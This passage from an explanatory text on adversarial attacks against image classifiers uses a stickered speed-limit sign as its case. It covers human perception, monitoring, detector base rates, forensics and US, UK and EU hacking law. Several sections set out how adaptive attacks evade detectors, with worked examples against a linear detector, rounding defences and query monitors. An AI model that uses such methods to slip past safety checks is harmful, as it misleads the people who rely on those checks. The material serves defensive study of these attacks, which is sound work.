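A human reviewer would be a poor safeguard if the perturbation also misled the reviewer. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this with 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. Each picture appeared for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by flashes of noise, and the viewer chose between two categories such as cat and dog. The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 32 steps, which was enough to notice. People made more mistakes with the perturbed pictures than with clean ones, or with pictures that had the same perturbation added upside down. The upside-down version degrades the picture about as much, so poor image quality alone doesn't explain the errors. Viewers with no time limit generally weren't fooled.

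Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time pressure and used smaller changes, with about 390 people in each main experiment. People looked at two versions of one picture for as long as they liked and answered questions such as which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. When the changes were limited to 2 steps, people's choices matched the direction of the perturbation 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The choices of a neural network not used to make the perturbations matched it 85.3% of the time.

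The effect is real but far too small to make anyone misread a speed limit. When people had to say what a single picture showed, they made few errors even at a perturbation limit of 16. Veerabadran and colleagues also allow that part of the 2018 result may have arisen because the perturbation covered parts of the picture that people needed. In a cat-and-dog test without a time limit, errors were 13.5% with the large perturbation and 8.9% with the upside-down one.

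Researchers disagree about how similarly people and machines see adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can anticipate the labels machines will give them, while *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and machines dropped to near chance under tighter controls. Neither result suggests that someone with time to look would read the stickered 30 as an 80. A person checking the van's pictures would therefore be good at correcting the reading but much worse at recognising that someone had tampered with the sign.

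### Why the monitoring stays quiet

Nobody looks at most of the pictures a product processes, so the operator depends on software that watches the results. A natural thing to watch is confidence, but the classifier calculates its confidence from the same score that the attacker has changed. Suppose the two-category sign reader converts its total s into a confidence in "30" with the standard formula

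confidence in 30 = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The clean sign scored +0.5, which gives 62% confidence in 30, and the altered sign scored −0.5, which gives 62% confidence in 80. A monitor that looks for low confidence can't distinguish the two. If the attacker changes each value by 0.02 instead of 0.01, the score falls to −1.5 and the confidence in 80 rises to 82%, higher than the confidence in the right answer for the clean sign.

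Error rates don't help either. A developer can measure accuracy on test photographs because somebody has labelled each one with the correct answer, but nobody labels what the vans see on the road. The company can count how often its vans report 80, but one more 80 wouldn't stand out among thousands.

The company may have a second source to check a reading against. If a map gives the limit as 30 and the sign reader reports 80, then the sign, the reading or the map is wrong. A reading of 80 is also suspect if twenty other vans read the same sign as 30 last week. Such a conflict doesn't prove an attack, since the authorities may have changed the limit, but it is enough to treat the reading as doubtful before the van speeds up. Even if the company could not have recognised the stickers as an attack, it may still have been able to notice an 80 in a residential street. When an assistant is asked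 about a stranger's photograph, however, there is often nothing to compare the photograph with.

The operator also gets few warning signs before an attack. An attacker who works by trial and error against the product leaves a trail, such as the 320 queries that the winners of the phishing competition needed. A transfer attack can leave no trail, so the first altered picture the operator receives can be the one that causes harm. If the attacker rehearses on an online service from a private account, the test looks like any other upload. If the attacker rehearses on a second-hand van, the delivery company never sees the test.

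### Nine true alarms and ten thousand false ones

The operator could add a detector that examines the inputs themselves. Even a good one runs into a problem of numbers when attacks are rare. Take an online service that processes 10 million images a day, of which 10 are manipulated, and a detector that catches 90% of manipulated images and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary ones:

true alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9

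false alarms: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in 1,100 is right. In general, if p is the share of inputs that are manipulated, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of ordinary inputs it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are right = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

When only one image in a million is adversarial (p), the share of alarms that are right depends mostly on f, the rate at which the detector wrongly flags ordinary images. For half the alarms to be right, f would have to be about 1,100 times lower, or about 9 in 10 million.

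At two minutes per alarm, checking them all would take about 330 hours a day, or the full working day of some 42 people. If those people recognised altered images only as often as the participants who spotted 27.4%, they would confirm two or three of the nine attacks and miss the rest.

Available tools can be much less accurate than the one in the example. Fazlija and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o as a screen for altered images. It did not rate about 4.2% of untouched photographs as real, a rate that would cause some 420,000 false alarms a day on this service. It also caught only 29% of the images from the subtlest attack. The 90% in the example is also generous, because it assumes the attacker has not prepared for the detector.

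The rarity of attacks makes it hard to tell which alarms are true, but this matters much less if nobody has to investigate each one. Suppose each van reads 200 signs a day and uses the same detector. Each van will then have a false alarm about once every five days. If the van responds to every alarm by not speeding up until the next sign, a false alarm causes a short delay, and the company never has to find out which alarms were true.

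### After the accident

An alarm is more likely to be correct after something has gone wrong, because the investigator starts with a single image that the reader is known to have misread. If one in ten such misreadings were due to manipulation, the same detector's alarms would be correct 99% of the time. That figure is too high, because signs misread by accident tend to be dirty, damaged or badly lit, and the detector would probably flag many of those too. If it flagged 20% of accidental misreadings, one alarm in three would be correct, which is still far better than one in 1,100. The investigator can run this check only if the image still exists.

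Evidence of an attack may not last. An attacker can peel off stickers the same evening, the vehicle may record over its camera frames, and the developer may replace the software overnight. If the attack used sunlight shining through two slots in a canopy to cast stripes on the road, the stripes disappear as the sun moves. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* uses five years of sunlight data for five US cities to estimate how often such stripes would be long and bright enough to mislead a lane detector. For a typical road direction, the estimate was 9% to 17% of daylight hours with the canopy 10 metres up, and 2% to 4% at 5 metres. An investigator who arrived at a random hour would probably see no stripes, though the canopy might still be there.

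Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, wrote that developers were not building machine-learning systems with forensics in mind. They called for suitable logs, alerts during an attack and prepared plans for responding to one. For the sign reader, a reconstruction would need:

- the camera frames from the approach, exactly as the classifier received them;
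- the version of the software that was running, with its weights and settings;
- each reading with its score, time and position;
- the speed control's response to the readings;
- the sign and the stickers, or close photographs of them.

Investigators need the exact frames the classifier received, because compression can erase the effect of an attack. In the shadow experiments, very heavy JPEG compression stopped 39% to 45% of previously successful attacks from working. If an investigator replays a compressed copy of the van's picture, the classifier might therefore correctly output 30, even though it output 80 for the original.

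With the right records, the investigator can run the old software on the old frames and check whether it again reads the sign as 80. The investigator can then replace the stickers in the picture with clean sign and rerun the software. If it now reads 30, the stickers probably caused the misreading. The test needs a control because editing any part of a picture might change the reading. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* provides an example of such a test. Reducing the contrast of the false stripes made the false lane disappear in 84% to 99% of successful attacks, depending on the lane-detection program, while the same edit to another patch of road did so in only 2% to 18%.

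Intent is harder to establish. A computed perturbation usually depends on its exact arrangement. In experiments by Elsayed and colleagues, perturbations fooled two networks they had not been made for in 57% to 89% of cases, but the same perturbations turned upside down changed fewer than 1.5% of answers. An investigator could rearrange the stickers at random on a copy of the sign. If the classifier reads 80 only with the original arrangement, somebody may have calculated it. But innocent graffiti could pass the same test, because investigators examine only the graffiti that happened to cause a misreading. Analysing the picture also cannot identify who put the stickers there, so the police would need ordinary evidence, such as a witness or the files on a suspect's computer.

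If the frames are gone and the updated software reads a new sign correctly, the company can't reproduce the error, but the stickers may still have caused the crash. Redgrave and Czajka note that people can learn from mistakes only when those mistakes are explained. Without an explanation, the company would probably record the crash as an ordinary error and leave the weakness in place.

Different parties also hold the records, and the developer may have bought parts of the reader from others. Siva Kumar and colleagues give the example of a drone maker that takes a model from academic researchers, converts it to other software and runs it on a commercial cloud. This makes it hard to establish which component failed. The applicable liability rules determine what a court may presume when records are missing.

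Instead of storing every frame, each van could save the last half-minute of pictures whenever it brakes hard, the reported speed limit jumps, or the reading conflicts with the map. The jump from 30 to 80 would have triggered such a recording before the van reached the pedestrian, even if nobody had recognised an attack. The company can ask for this function when it buys the reader, and the developer can archive each version of the software before replacing it.

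## Why automatic detectors fail against a prepared attacker

A detector's success rate applies only to the attacks it was tested on. A developer who reports that a detector catches 90% of manipulated images has usually made those images with standard methods designed only to fool the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool both the classifier and the detector at once. Since 2017, such "adaptive attacks" have defeated many published detectors. A theorem also gives reason to distrust any detector that seems much stronger than the best classifiers.

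### What detectors look for

Some detectors run a statistical test on the pixels, often using principal component analysis. This method describes each image as a mixture of standard patterns, ranked by how much the amount of each pattern varies among ordinary images. An adversarial perturbation may add too much of the patterns that hardly vary, which causes the detector to flag the image.

Other detectors examine a network's activations, the thousands of intermediate values it computes between the pixels and the answer. If the sign reader answers 80, a detector can check whether the activations resemble those that real 80 signs produce. This ties the detector to one network. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, moved such detectors to different networks without adapting them. The detectors then gave an altered image a higher suspicion score than a clean one only about 30% of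 the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer that replaces the network in its sign reader would therefore have to adapt the detector too.

A detector can also simplify the image, by blurring it or reducing the number of brightness levels, and check whether the classifier's answer changes. In the earlier sign reader example, changing every brightness value by 0.01 turns the answer from 30 to 80. If all the clean values are whole tenths, such as 0.3 or 0.8, rounding the altered values to the nearest tenth restores the clean image. The answer then goes back to 30, and the detector flags the disagreement.

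An attacker who knows about the rounding would change only 100 of the values, by 0.1 each. This lowers the score by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.0, exactly as before, but the changes survive the rounding. The reader outputs 80 both times, so the detector does not flag the input. However, the perturbation is about three times as large in straight-line length, so people may notice it more easily.

The last kind of detector looks for series of similar queries. An attacker who has no suitable model to practise on can send the product one slightly changed image after another and use its answers to choose the next change. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reports that two such attacks usually take roughly 20,000 to 35,000 queries per image. One monitor, Blacklight, stores fingerprints of small pieces of every image it receives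 and flags a new image that shares too many of them with an earlier one.

### Ten detectors in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. The test images were handwritten digits and small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and aeroplanes. Their simulated attacker either did not know that a detector existed, knew how the developer had trained it, or had a complete copy of it.

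Without a detector, their attack looks for an altered image x̂ that minimises

‖x̂ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x̂)

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The loss ℓ is low when the classifier gives the wrong answer that the attacker wants, and the constant c sets the balance between the two aims. To deal with a detector, the attacker adds a second loss:

‖x̂ − x‖² + c · ( ℓ(x̂) + ℓ_D(x̂) )

Here ℓ_D is zero when the detector accepts the image and rises as the image becomes more suspicious. The attacker follows the gradient of this expression, using the same routine as before. If the detector is a neural network, Carlini and Wagner could also add it to the classifier as an extra category, "manipulated", and run an ordinary targeted attack on the combined network. An image that the combined network classifies as "80" is therefore not classified as "manipulated".

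Evading a detector this way does not always require a larger perturbation. Suppose a detector, like the sign reader, computes a weighted sum of the image's 1,000 brightness values. Its own weights are each +0.1 or −0.1, and it flags any image whose total is above zero. The clean sign's total is −0.3. When the attacker changes every value by 0.01 to fool the reader, 750 of the changes happen to raise the detector's total and 250 lower it. Each change moves the total by 0.001, so the net rise is 500 × 0.001 = 0.5. The total reaches +0.2, and the detector flags the image.

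The attacker now halves the 750 changes that raise the detector's total and keeps the other 250:

reader: 0.5 − 250 × 0.001 − 750 × 0.0005 = −0.125, so it still answers 80

detector: −0.3 − 250 × 0.001 + 750 × 0.0005 = −0.175, so it raises no alarm

The new perturbation is smaller than the old one, but it still leaves the reader with 53% confidence in 80, down from 62%.

This would not work if every change that fooled the reader also raised the detector's total. But such a detector would have the reader's weights with plus and minus swapped, and it would flag every image that the reader classifies as 80, including real 80 signs.

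Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors. Four of them show how differently a detector can perform against an unaware attacker and a prepared one:

| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker with a copy of it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "manipulated" category, trained into the classifier | Caught 98.5% of altered digits | Every attack succeeded, with changes 10% larger than before |
| Second network that reads the activations | Caught 81% of altered photographs, but flagged 28% of ordinary ones | Missed the altered photographs; changes 34% larger, still invisible |
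| Test of how typical the activations are | Caught altered digits, but rated 80% of altered photographs as more typical than the originals | Missed altered digits; changes 86% larger, which people begin to notice |
| Repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off | Caught 75% of altered digits and 95% of altered photographs | Still caught 60% at the first attempt, then failed |

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had believed, even against an attacker unaware of the detector, often because the developers had tested them only on weak attacks. The network that takes activations as input caught 99% of the inputs made with simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method, but only 81% of those made with Carlini and Wagner's attack.

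One statistical test had worked only because of a quirk in the dataset. The border pixels in the set of handwritten digits are almost always exactly black, and a computed perturbation makes them very slightly grey. The test picked up this difference, which has nothing to do with adversarial examples in general. It found no difference on photographs, and on digits an attacker could leave the border unchanged.

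A failed attack can easily mislead a developer, as the detector with random switching shows. Carlini and Wagner's first combined objective was badly suited to following gradients, so the detector still caught most of the images. They then required each image to fool a sample of the randomised networks at once. A developer who had stopped after the first attempt would have wrongly reported that the detector withstands adaptive attacks.

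Keeping the detector secret helped little. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of the first detector in the table, each on a different half of the training images, then attacked one copy and tested the resulting images on the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, as often as without a detector, and needed changes only 4% larger. However, this attacker had good training data and knew the type of detector, both of which the stranger with the stickers would have to guess.

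Other defences, not all of them detectors, followed the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues cite one study that got around seven of the nine defences it examined from a 2018 conference, and another that broke all thirteen in a group published between 2018 and 2020.

### Tramèr's theorem

Past failures don't prove that the next detector will fail, but Tramèr (ICML 2022) offers a more general argument. He proves that a detector that withstands every attack of a given size would also solve the seemingly harder problem of correctly classifying images altered by attacks half that size.

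In the theorem, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an image instead of answering. It is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

- it accepts x and classifies it correctly;
- for every image within ε of x, it either rejects the image or classifies it correctly.

The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything. From any such detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that always gives an answer. When an image x̂ arrives, the classifier works as follows:

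1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, give its answer.
2. If it rejects, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and give the detector's answer for that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on x at distance ε, and an attacker has moved x to some x̂ no more than ε/2 away. The new classifier is right in every case:

- An answer from step 1 is correct because x̂ lies within ε of x, where the detector accepts nothing that it misclassifies.
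- An answer from step 2 belongs to an image x′ within ε/2 of x̂. The distance from x to x′ is at most the distance from x to x̂ plus the distance from x̂ to x′, so at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. The detector's answer for x′ is therefore correct too.
- Step 3 never happens, because the clean image x is itself within ε/2 of x̂, and the detector accepts it.

So the classifier is robust at distance ε/2 on at least as many images as the detector is at distance ε, and its accuracy on clean images is at least as high.

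To illustrate the argument, suppose inputs are points on a line, with the clean 30 sign at 0 and ε equal to 8. The detector accepts points from −1 to 1 as 30, rejects every other point within 8 of the clean sign, and accepts a point at 9 as 80. If an attacker moves the sign to 4, the detector rejects it. The new classifier then searches every point within 4 of the moved sign, from 0 to 8. In that range, the detector accepts the points from 0 to 1 as 30 and rejects the rest, so the classifier answers 30.

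If the attacker moves the sign to 5 instead, the search runs from 1 to 9. It may find the point at 9 first and return 80. The detector still correctly rejects the image at 5, but the classifier may not recover the right answer. Similarly, an error-correcting code, which protects messages against noise, can correct only about half as many errors as it can detect.

The theorem also works in reverse. Given a classifier robust at ε/2, a detector can reject any image that has a differently classified neighbour within ε/2. An attacker can then get a wrong answer through only with an image whose whole neighbourhood shares that answer. If the altered image is within ε of the clean one, the point halfway between them is in both neighbourhoods, and a robust classifier labels that point correctly, so the detector rejects the altered image. The detector also rejects some clean images, so its accuracy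 on clean images is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

### Twelve claims out of fourteen

Tramèr used the theorem to check published results. He took 14 detectors, worked out how robust a classifier each one implied, and compared that classifier with the best one known. Where a paper gave only error rates, he used the bound

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false alarms + missed attacks + ordinary errors)

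The accuracy claimed for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than any known. One paper claimed 75% robust accuracy for a detector for small photographs, against perturbations of length 2.9. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at length 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. The gap was small in a few cases, such as 43% against 36%. None of the papers claimed a breakthrough in classification.

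One detector for handwritten digits supposedly withstood perturbations of length up to 8.9. That is impossible, because the average distance from one digit to the nearest example of a different digit is much smaller, so an attacker allowed changes that large could turn a 3 into a real 8. Tramèr's main explanation for the inflated figures is that most of the developers had tried only fixed attacks, and none designed to evade the detector.

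A few defences have a mathematically proven robust accuracy, which testing with a weak attack cannot inflate. Their results closely fit the theorem's prediction. One classifier had a proven robust accuracy of 39% on small photographs when no pixel value could change by more than 4 steps out of 255, and a separately developed detector had 37% at 8 steps.

### What the theorem leaves open

The new classifier is far too slow to use. If ε is 8 steps per pixel value, it must search every image within 4 steps. Each value then has nine possible settings, so an image with 1,000 values has 9¹⁰⁰⁰ neighbours. A fast and robust detector could therefore exist even if no fast classifier matched it. Tramèr doubts this because robust classifiers currently seem to be limited by a shortage of training data, not of computing power, and his construction needs no extra data. His doubt is a judgement about the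 current evidence, not part of the proof.

The theorem ties progress on detection to progress on classification, but it does not rule out robust detection. If developers learn to train much more robust classifiers, better detectors should become possible too.

The size limit matters for the van because the proof doesn't cover every way of measuring size. It needs a measure under which two changes together are never larger than the sum of their separate sizes. Researchers usually measure a sticker by the size of the patch it covers, which doesn't meet this requirement, because two small patches in opposite corners of a sign don't fit under one small sticker. Tramèr leaves open whether a similar result holds for patches, so a developer can't cite his theorem to show that stickers on a sign are undetectable.

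The theorem concerns the worst image within a given distance, and an attacker has to find that image. A detector can still catch nearly everyone who doesn't look for it, as some of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested did on handwritten digits. A cheap detector may well be worth having against someone who has downloaded a standard attack program, but its developer can't quote the same catch rate for an attacker who has studied the detector.

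### Detectors published in 2026

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues found no defence that was robust in practice, had provable guarantees and also scaled to large models that handle both images and text. Newer detectors have still faced harder tests than the detectors of 2017 did, though some of these tests are much harder than others.

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network, the verifier, to check the classifier's answers. Throughout training, they generated images that fooled the classifier and challenged the current version of the verifier, so that the verifier could learn from them. They set its threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary images. At that rate, a van that reads 200 signs a day would get about ten false alarms daily.

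Vashagh and Razavi-Far then attacked the classifier and the verifier together, changing no pixel value by more than 8 steps. Of the attacks that fooled the classifier, between 51% and 57.5% also got past the verifier. Four older detectors, based on confidence or activations, let through 97% to 100% of attacks aimed directly at them. The verifier did better because of the training, without which it let through 99.8% of attacks on one set of photographs.

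Catching over 40% of adaptive attacks is progress, but that rate depended on the kind of perturbation the attacker chose. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far limited the total length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, about 95% of attacks passed on two of the three image sets, and 38% on the third. An attacker with copies of both networks can also check in advance which altered images will pass and use only those, although the stranger in the van example has only one sign to alter.

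In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far took a detector that reads a network's activations, adapted it to each new network, and again attacked the classifier and detector together. The detector rated an altered image as more suspicious than an unaltered one about 88% of the time. With a fixed threshold, it sorted only 71% of images correctly. It also has to run the old network alongside the new one.

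**Testing images in batches.** *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones. It measures how widely the activations spread within each group and how much they vary when random noise is added to the images. Carlini and Wagner had found that an earlier batch test failed even when given 10,000 altered photographs. The new test flagged every batch of 10 altered images, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a perturbation limit of 4 steps.

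Zhou and colleagues then let the attacker optimise against the test. Detection fell to 82% for batches of 10, but returned to 100% for batches of 30. An attacker can hide most signs of manipulation in each image, but the remaining signs seem to add up across a batch.

These batches contained nothing but altered images. The test is much weaker when most of the batch is clean, even against an attacker who has not prepared for it:

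| Altered images in a batch of 50 | Batches flagged |
|---|---|
| 50 | 100% |
| 20 | 90% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 0 | 4% |

A batch test would probably miss a single doctored photograph among 49 ordinary uploads. The van's camera does take many pictures of the same stickers, but the test can also flag twenty pictures of one harmless, ordinary sign, because they too differ from a varied reference set. The test is better suited to an online service under sustained attack.

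**Measuring power consumption.** *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) describes a detector based on the idea that unusual activations change how much electricity a chip draws. Paul and Zuzak placed a small resistor in the power supply of two simple microcontrollers and recorded power traces for about 100 ordinary inputs per category. They then compared each new input's trace with those recorded for the category the classifier had chosen. In 318,400 tests with digits, small photographs and spoken commands, the detector missed 40 altered inputs and raised no false alarms. On the chip itself, the check added less than two milliseconds.

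These are by far the best figures among the 2026 detectors, but they come from tests against a weak adaptive attack. Paul and Zuzak's informed attacker knew the alarm threshold and responded only by shrinking the perturbation until the alarm stopped. In all 500 runs of each attack, the classifier had recovered the right answer by the time the alarm stopped. The attacker never included the power trace in the attack's objective, although optimizing against the detector is what defeated the detectors of 2017. An attacker could try this by requiring the activations for the stickered sign to resemble those for a real 80, but it is unknown whether the power trace would then look ordinary. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used a similar requirement to make training images for their verifier.

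An ageing chip or a software update can also change the power trace, so someone would have to repeat the recordings from time to time.

Lee and colleagues' monitor searches the queries sent to a classifier for series of similar images, then checks whether the classifier's confidence follows a trend across each series. It usually does in an attack, because each query depends on the answers to earlier ones. The second check is important for cameras because their successive frames are nearly identical. Blacklight, at its default settings, flagged at least 96 of 100 harmless series of camera stills, while Lee and colleagues' monitor flagged none.

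The new monitor needs a record of past queries and the classifier's confidence in each. It caught nearly all the attack queries, with an average false-positive rate of zero on small photographs and 6% on larger ones. On average, it identified an attack within 20 to 45 queries, long before most attacks of this kind would succeed.

Lee and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack called OARS, which probes a monitor to find how much random noise will hide the similarity between queries. It never succeeded against their similarity check within 50,000 queries, although it succeeded against Blacklight on 35% or 55% of the larger photographs, depending on the underlying attack. This evidence is limited, because they tested only one method of adaptation, on 20 photographs from each of two image sets. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes another attack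 that varies its queries enough to avoid repeating fingerprints. Blacklight detected none of its runs, but 95% to 100% of those by rival attacks. Lee and colleagues did not test their monitor against this attack.

No query monitor can stop a transfer attack, which needs no series of queries to the product.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a detector for models that answer questions about pictures. Its test set contains equal numbers of clean and altered images, and the researchers aim for a false-alarm rate of 2%. If such a detector caught 90% of altered images, 98% of its alarms would be correct in the test, but only about one alarm in 22,000 would be correct if one image in a million were altered. The researchers also test the detector on attacks made with a different method from the one used to set it up. That is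 a sensible check for new attacks, but attacks aimed at the detector itself are harder to catch.

### Who could install them

The delivery company could not add most of these detectors to its sealed sign reader without the developer's cooperation. The batch test and *GraphRectify* both need the network's activations, and training the verifier requires gradients from the classifier. A query monitor suits a company that runs an online service and already sees every upload, but it would give little protection to a van that passes a sign once.

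Power monitoring is the exception. Paul and Zuzak designed it for a buyer who has the hardware but no access to the model, and one of their examples is a company that installs another firm's recognition software in a driver-assistance camera. But they tested it only on very small models, and a commercial sign reader may run on a much busier chip.

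## Attackers: when fooling a classifier is a crime or a civil wrong

Most people's first thought is that whoever put the stickers on the 30 sign should pay for the pedestrian's injuries. That can happen only if the stranger committed a crime or civil wrong that caused the injuries, can be found, and has enough money to pay. Finding a law that the stranger broke is fairly easy, but the obvious candidate, the law against hacking, fits badly.

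### Stickers under the American hacking statute

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main US federal anti-hacking law, contains two relevant offences. Under the U.S. Code, the access offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, and thereby obtaining information. The transmission offence is knowingly causing "the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causing damage, without authorization, to a protected computer. Almost any computer that affects interstate commerce is protected, so the van's sign reader would be. Damage covers anything that impairs a system, a program or the information in it, by corrupting it or making it unavailable.

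The access offence doesn't cover the stickers, because the stranger never enters the van's computer and gets no information out of it. It is less clear whether the transmission offence does. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) discusses a hypothetical founder of a driverless-car company who learns how to deface a stop sign so that cars misread it. The founder takes the company's own fleet off the road and defaces signs near a competitor's plant, and someone is injured.

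A prosecutor could argue that the founder caused the sign to transmit information to the car. If the founder had caused the same crash by breaking into the car's software, the CFAA would almost certainly apply. Courts tend to read the Act broadly when public safety is at stake. In *United States v. Mitra*, a court treated a radio signal that jammed police and emergency communications as a transmission. The founder's lawyer could reply that the founder did not bypass any security measure, that a small change to the scenery is hardly a transmission, and that the detector was not damaged. Calo and colleagues found the two arguments about equally strong.

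Later rulings on other kinds of transmission haven't settled the matter. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, quote a court that defined the items on the statute's list as "something that can be sent to a computer to make it do something". The light from a stickered sign might just qualify. But at a hearing in 2008, another judge suggested reading "information" narrowly, because the words beside it are technical. It is also unclear whether the attacker transmits anything, because the van's own camera takes the picture. Albert and colleagues discuss a similar problem with prompt injection, when an innocent user's software fetches a web page containing hidden instructions. The user is then arguably the one who transmits them.

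Damage is probably the hardest element to prove. Once the van has passed the sign, the van's sign reader works as well as before. The prosecutor would have to argue that the wrong speed limit in the van's memory was itself an impairment of information. *Pulte Homes* (2011) gives that argument some support. In that case, a federal appeals court held that a transmission causes damage if it "weakens a sound computer system" or makes the system less usable, but the case involved a flood of calls and emails that disrupted a company's communications.

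The prison sentence depends heavily on these definitions. Someone who commits the transmission offence and at least recklessly causes serious injury faces up to 20 years, or up to life if someone dies. If a misread sign isn't "damage", they have not committed this offence.

### Uploads, repeated queries and *Van Buren*

An attacker who uploads an altered picture to a classifier usually has permission to use the computer that runs it. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) analysed the case of a paying customer of an online image classifier. At the time, federal appeals courts disagreed about when such a customer exceeds authorized access. Four took a broad view, under which it was enough to use the service for an improper purpose, such as one its terms prohibited. Three took a narrow view, which required the customer to get around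 a technical barrier.

| What the customer does | Access offence, narrow view | Access offence, broad view | Transmission offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alters a picture to get a wrong answer | No | No | No |
| Copies the model by querying it | No | Possible | No |
| Makes the model do a different job | No | Yes | Yes |
| Corrupts the training data | No | Possible | Yes |

Siva Kumar and colleagues concluded that the altered picture causes no damage because the service remains intact and usable. A 2018 paper by Siva Kumar and colleagues had described a perturbation as transmitted code that damages a self-driving car. A car crash is much more serious than a wrong answer from a website, but the statute has only one definition of damage. If an altered picture doesn't impair an image classifier, it is hard to see why stickers would impair a sign reader.

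The Supreme Court settled the disagreement about access in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had searched a police database to sell the information. Because he was entitled to use the database, his improper purpose did not make the search a CFAA offence. The Court described access as a gate that is either up or down. A user exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from a part of the system that is closed to them, such as a file or folder, not by misusing a part that is open. The 2020 paper had predicted a narrow ruling.

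*Van Buren* leaves the answer in the first row of the table much the same but makes it more secure. On the broad view, the customer escaped liability only because the terms in the example, which were based on Google's, did not forbid misleading pictures. Before *Van Buren*, a service that did forbid them might have had a case in some parts of the country. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) states that, under current law, misusing a site to which one has lawful access does not violate the CFAA.

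The same reasoning protects most attackers who send long series of queries. The query attacks described earlier need roughly 20,000 to 35,000 attempts per image. A clause banning them would not make them unauthorized access, and a warning letter may not either. ZwillGen's *Federal Court Rules Cease-and-Desist Letter Insufficient to Revoke Authorization for CFAA Claim* (2024) describes a 2024 case in which a court held that a company could not use a letter to bar particular visitors from its public website when it had put up no technical barrier. But in 2016 an appeals court found that a company had violated the CFAA by continuing to send automated messages to Facebook users after Facebook told it to stop. According to American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, it remains uncertain whether letters or terms of service can legally bar access.

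The service would have a better claim if it blocked the attacker's account and the attacker came back under another name. It could also rely on the transmission offence if the queries slowed it down, as the emails did in *Pulte Homes*. But 35,000 queries spread over a day average one every two and a half seconds, which would hardly slow a large service.

*Van Buren* was about access, so it did little to settle the dispute over the stickers that Calo and colleagues had described. State law can also be broader than federal law. Geiger and Chopra report in *Virginia Supreme Court Expands Computer Crime Law, Raising Legal Issues for Ethical Hackers* that a November 2024 ruling made any unauthorized use of a computer a hacking crime in Virginia.

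### Hacking law in Britain and the EU

British law fits the stickers better. Under section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by knowingly doing an unauthorised act "in relation to a computer", either intending to impair its operation or the reliability of its data, or being reckless about doing so. A prosecutor doesn't have to prove a transmission or a break-in. An 80 stored in place of a 30 looks very much like unreliable data.

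The stranger could argue that the delivery company had agreed to receive whatever its cameras saw. The High Court read such consent narrowly in *DPP v Lennon* (2006), where a teenager had sent a former employer about five million emails. The employer had implicitly agreed to receive emails, but not emails sent to disrupt its system. It is less clear that putting a sticker on a sign is an act "in relation to" the computer in a van that happens to pass later.

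The EU's rules are narrower. Directive 2013/40 requires member states to punish unauthorised access where the attacker breaches a security measure, which the stranger did not do. It also covers people who seriously hinder or interrupt a system's functioning by means such as inputting data, but a reader that misreads one sign and keeps working would hardly meet that test. The directive sets only a minimum, so national laws can go further.

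### Signs, fraud and injury

A prosecutor can charge the stranger with altering the sign, without having to establish what happened inside the van's computer. California's Vehicle Code prohibits attaching any material to an official traffic sign without authority. In England and Wales, section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to interfere intentionally with traffic equipment, without lawful authority or reasonable cause, if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. The maximum sentence is seven years.

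People can still read the stickered sign as 30, so an ordinary passer-by might see no danger in it. But section 22A also requires the court to consider what the accused actually knew. Someone who had tested the stickers on a second-hand van would have known the stickers could make a van speed up. In *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission recommended an aggravated form of the offence for England and Wales.

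The stickers may also be criminal damage. A court in 1986 treated chalk drawings on a pavement as damage because the council had to pay for cleaning, although rain would have washed them away. If the offender was at least reckless about whether the damage would endanger someone's life, the maximum sentence in England and Wales is life imprisonment.

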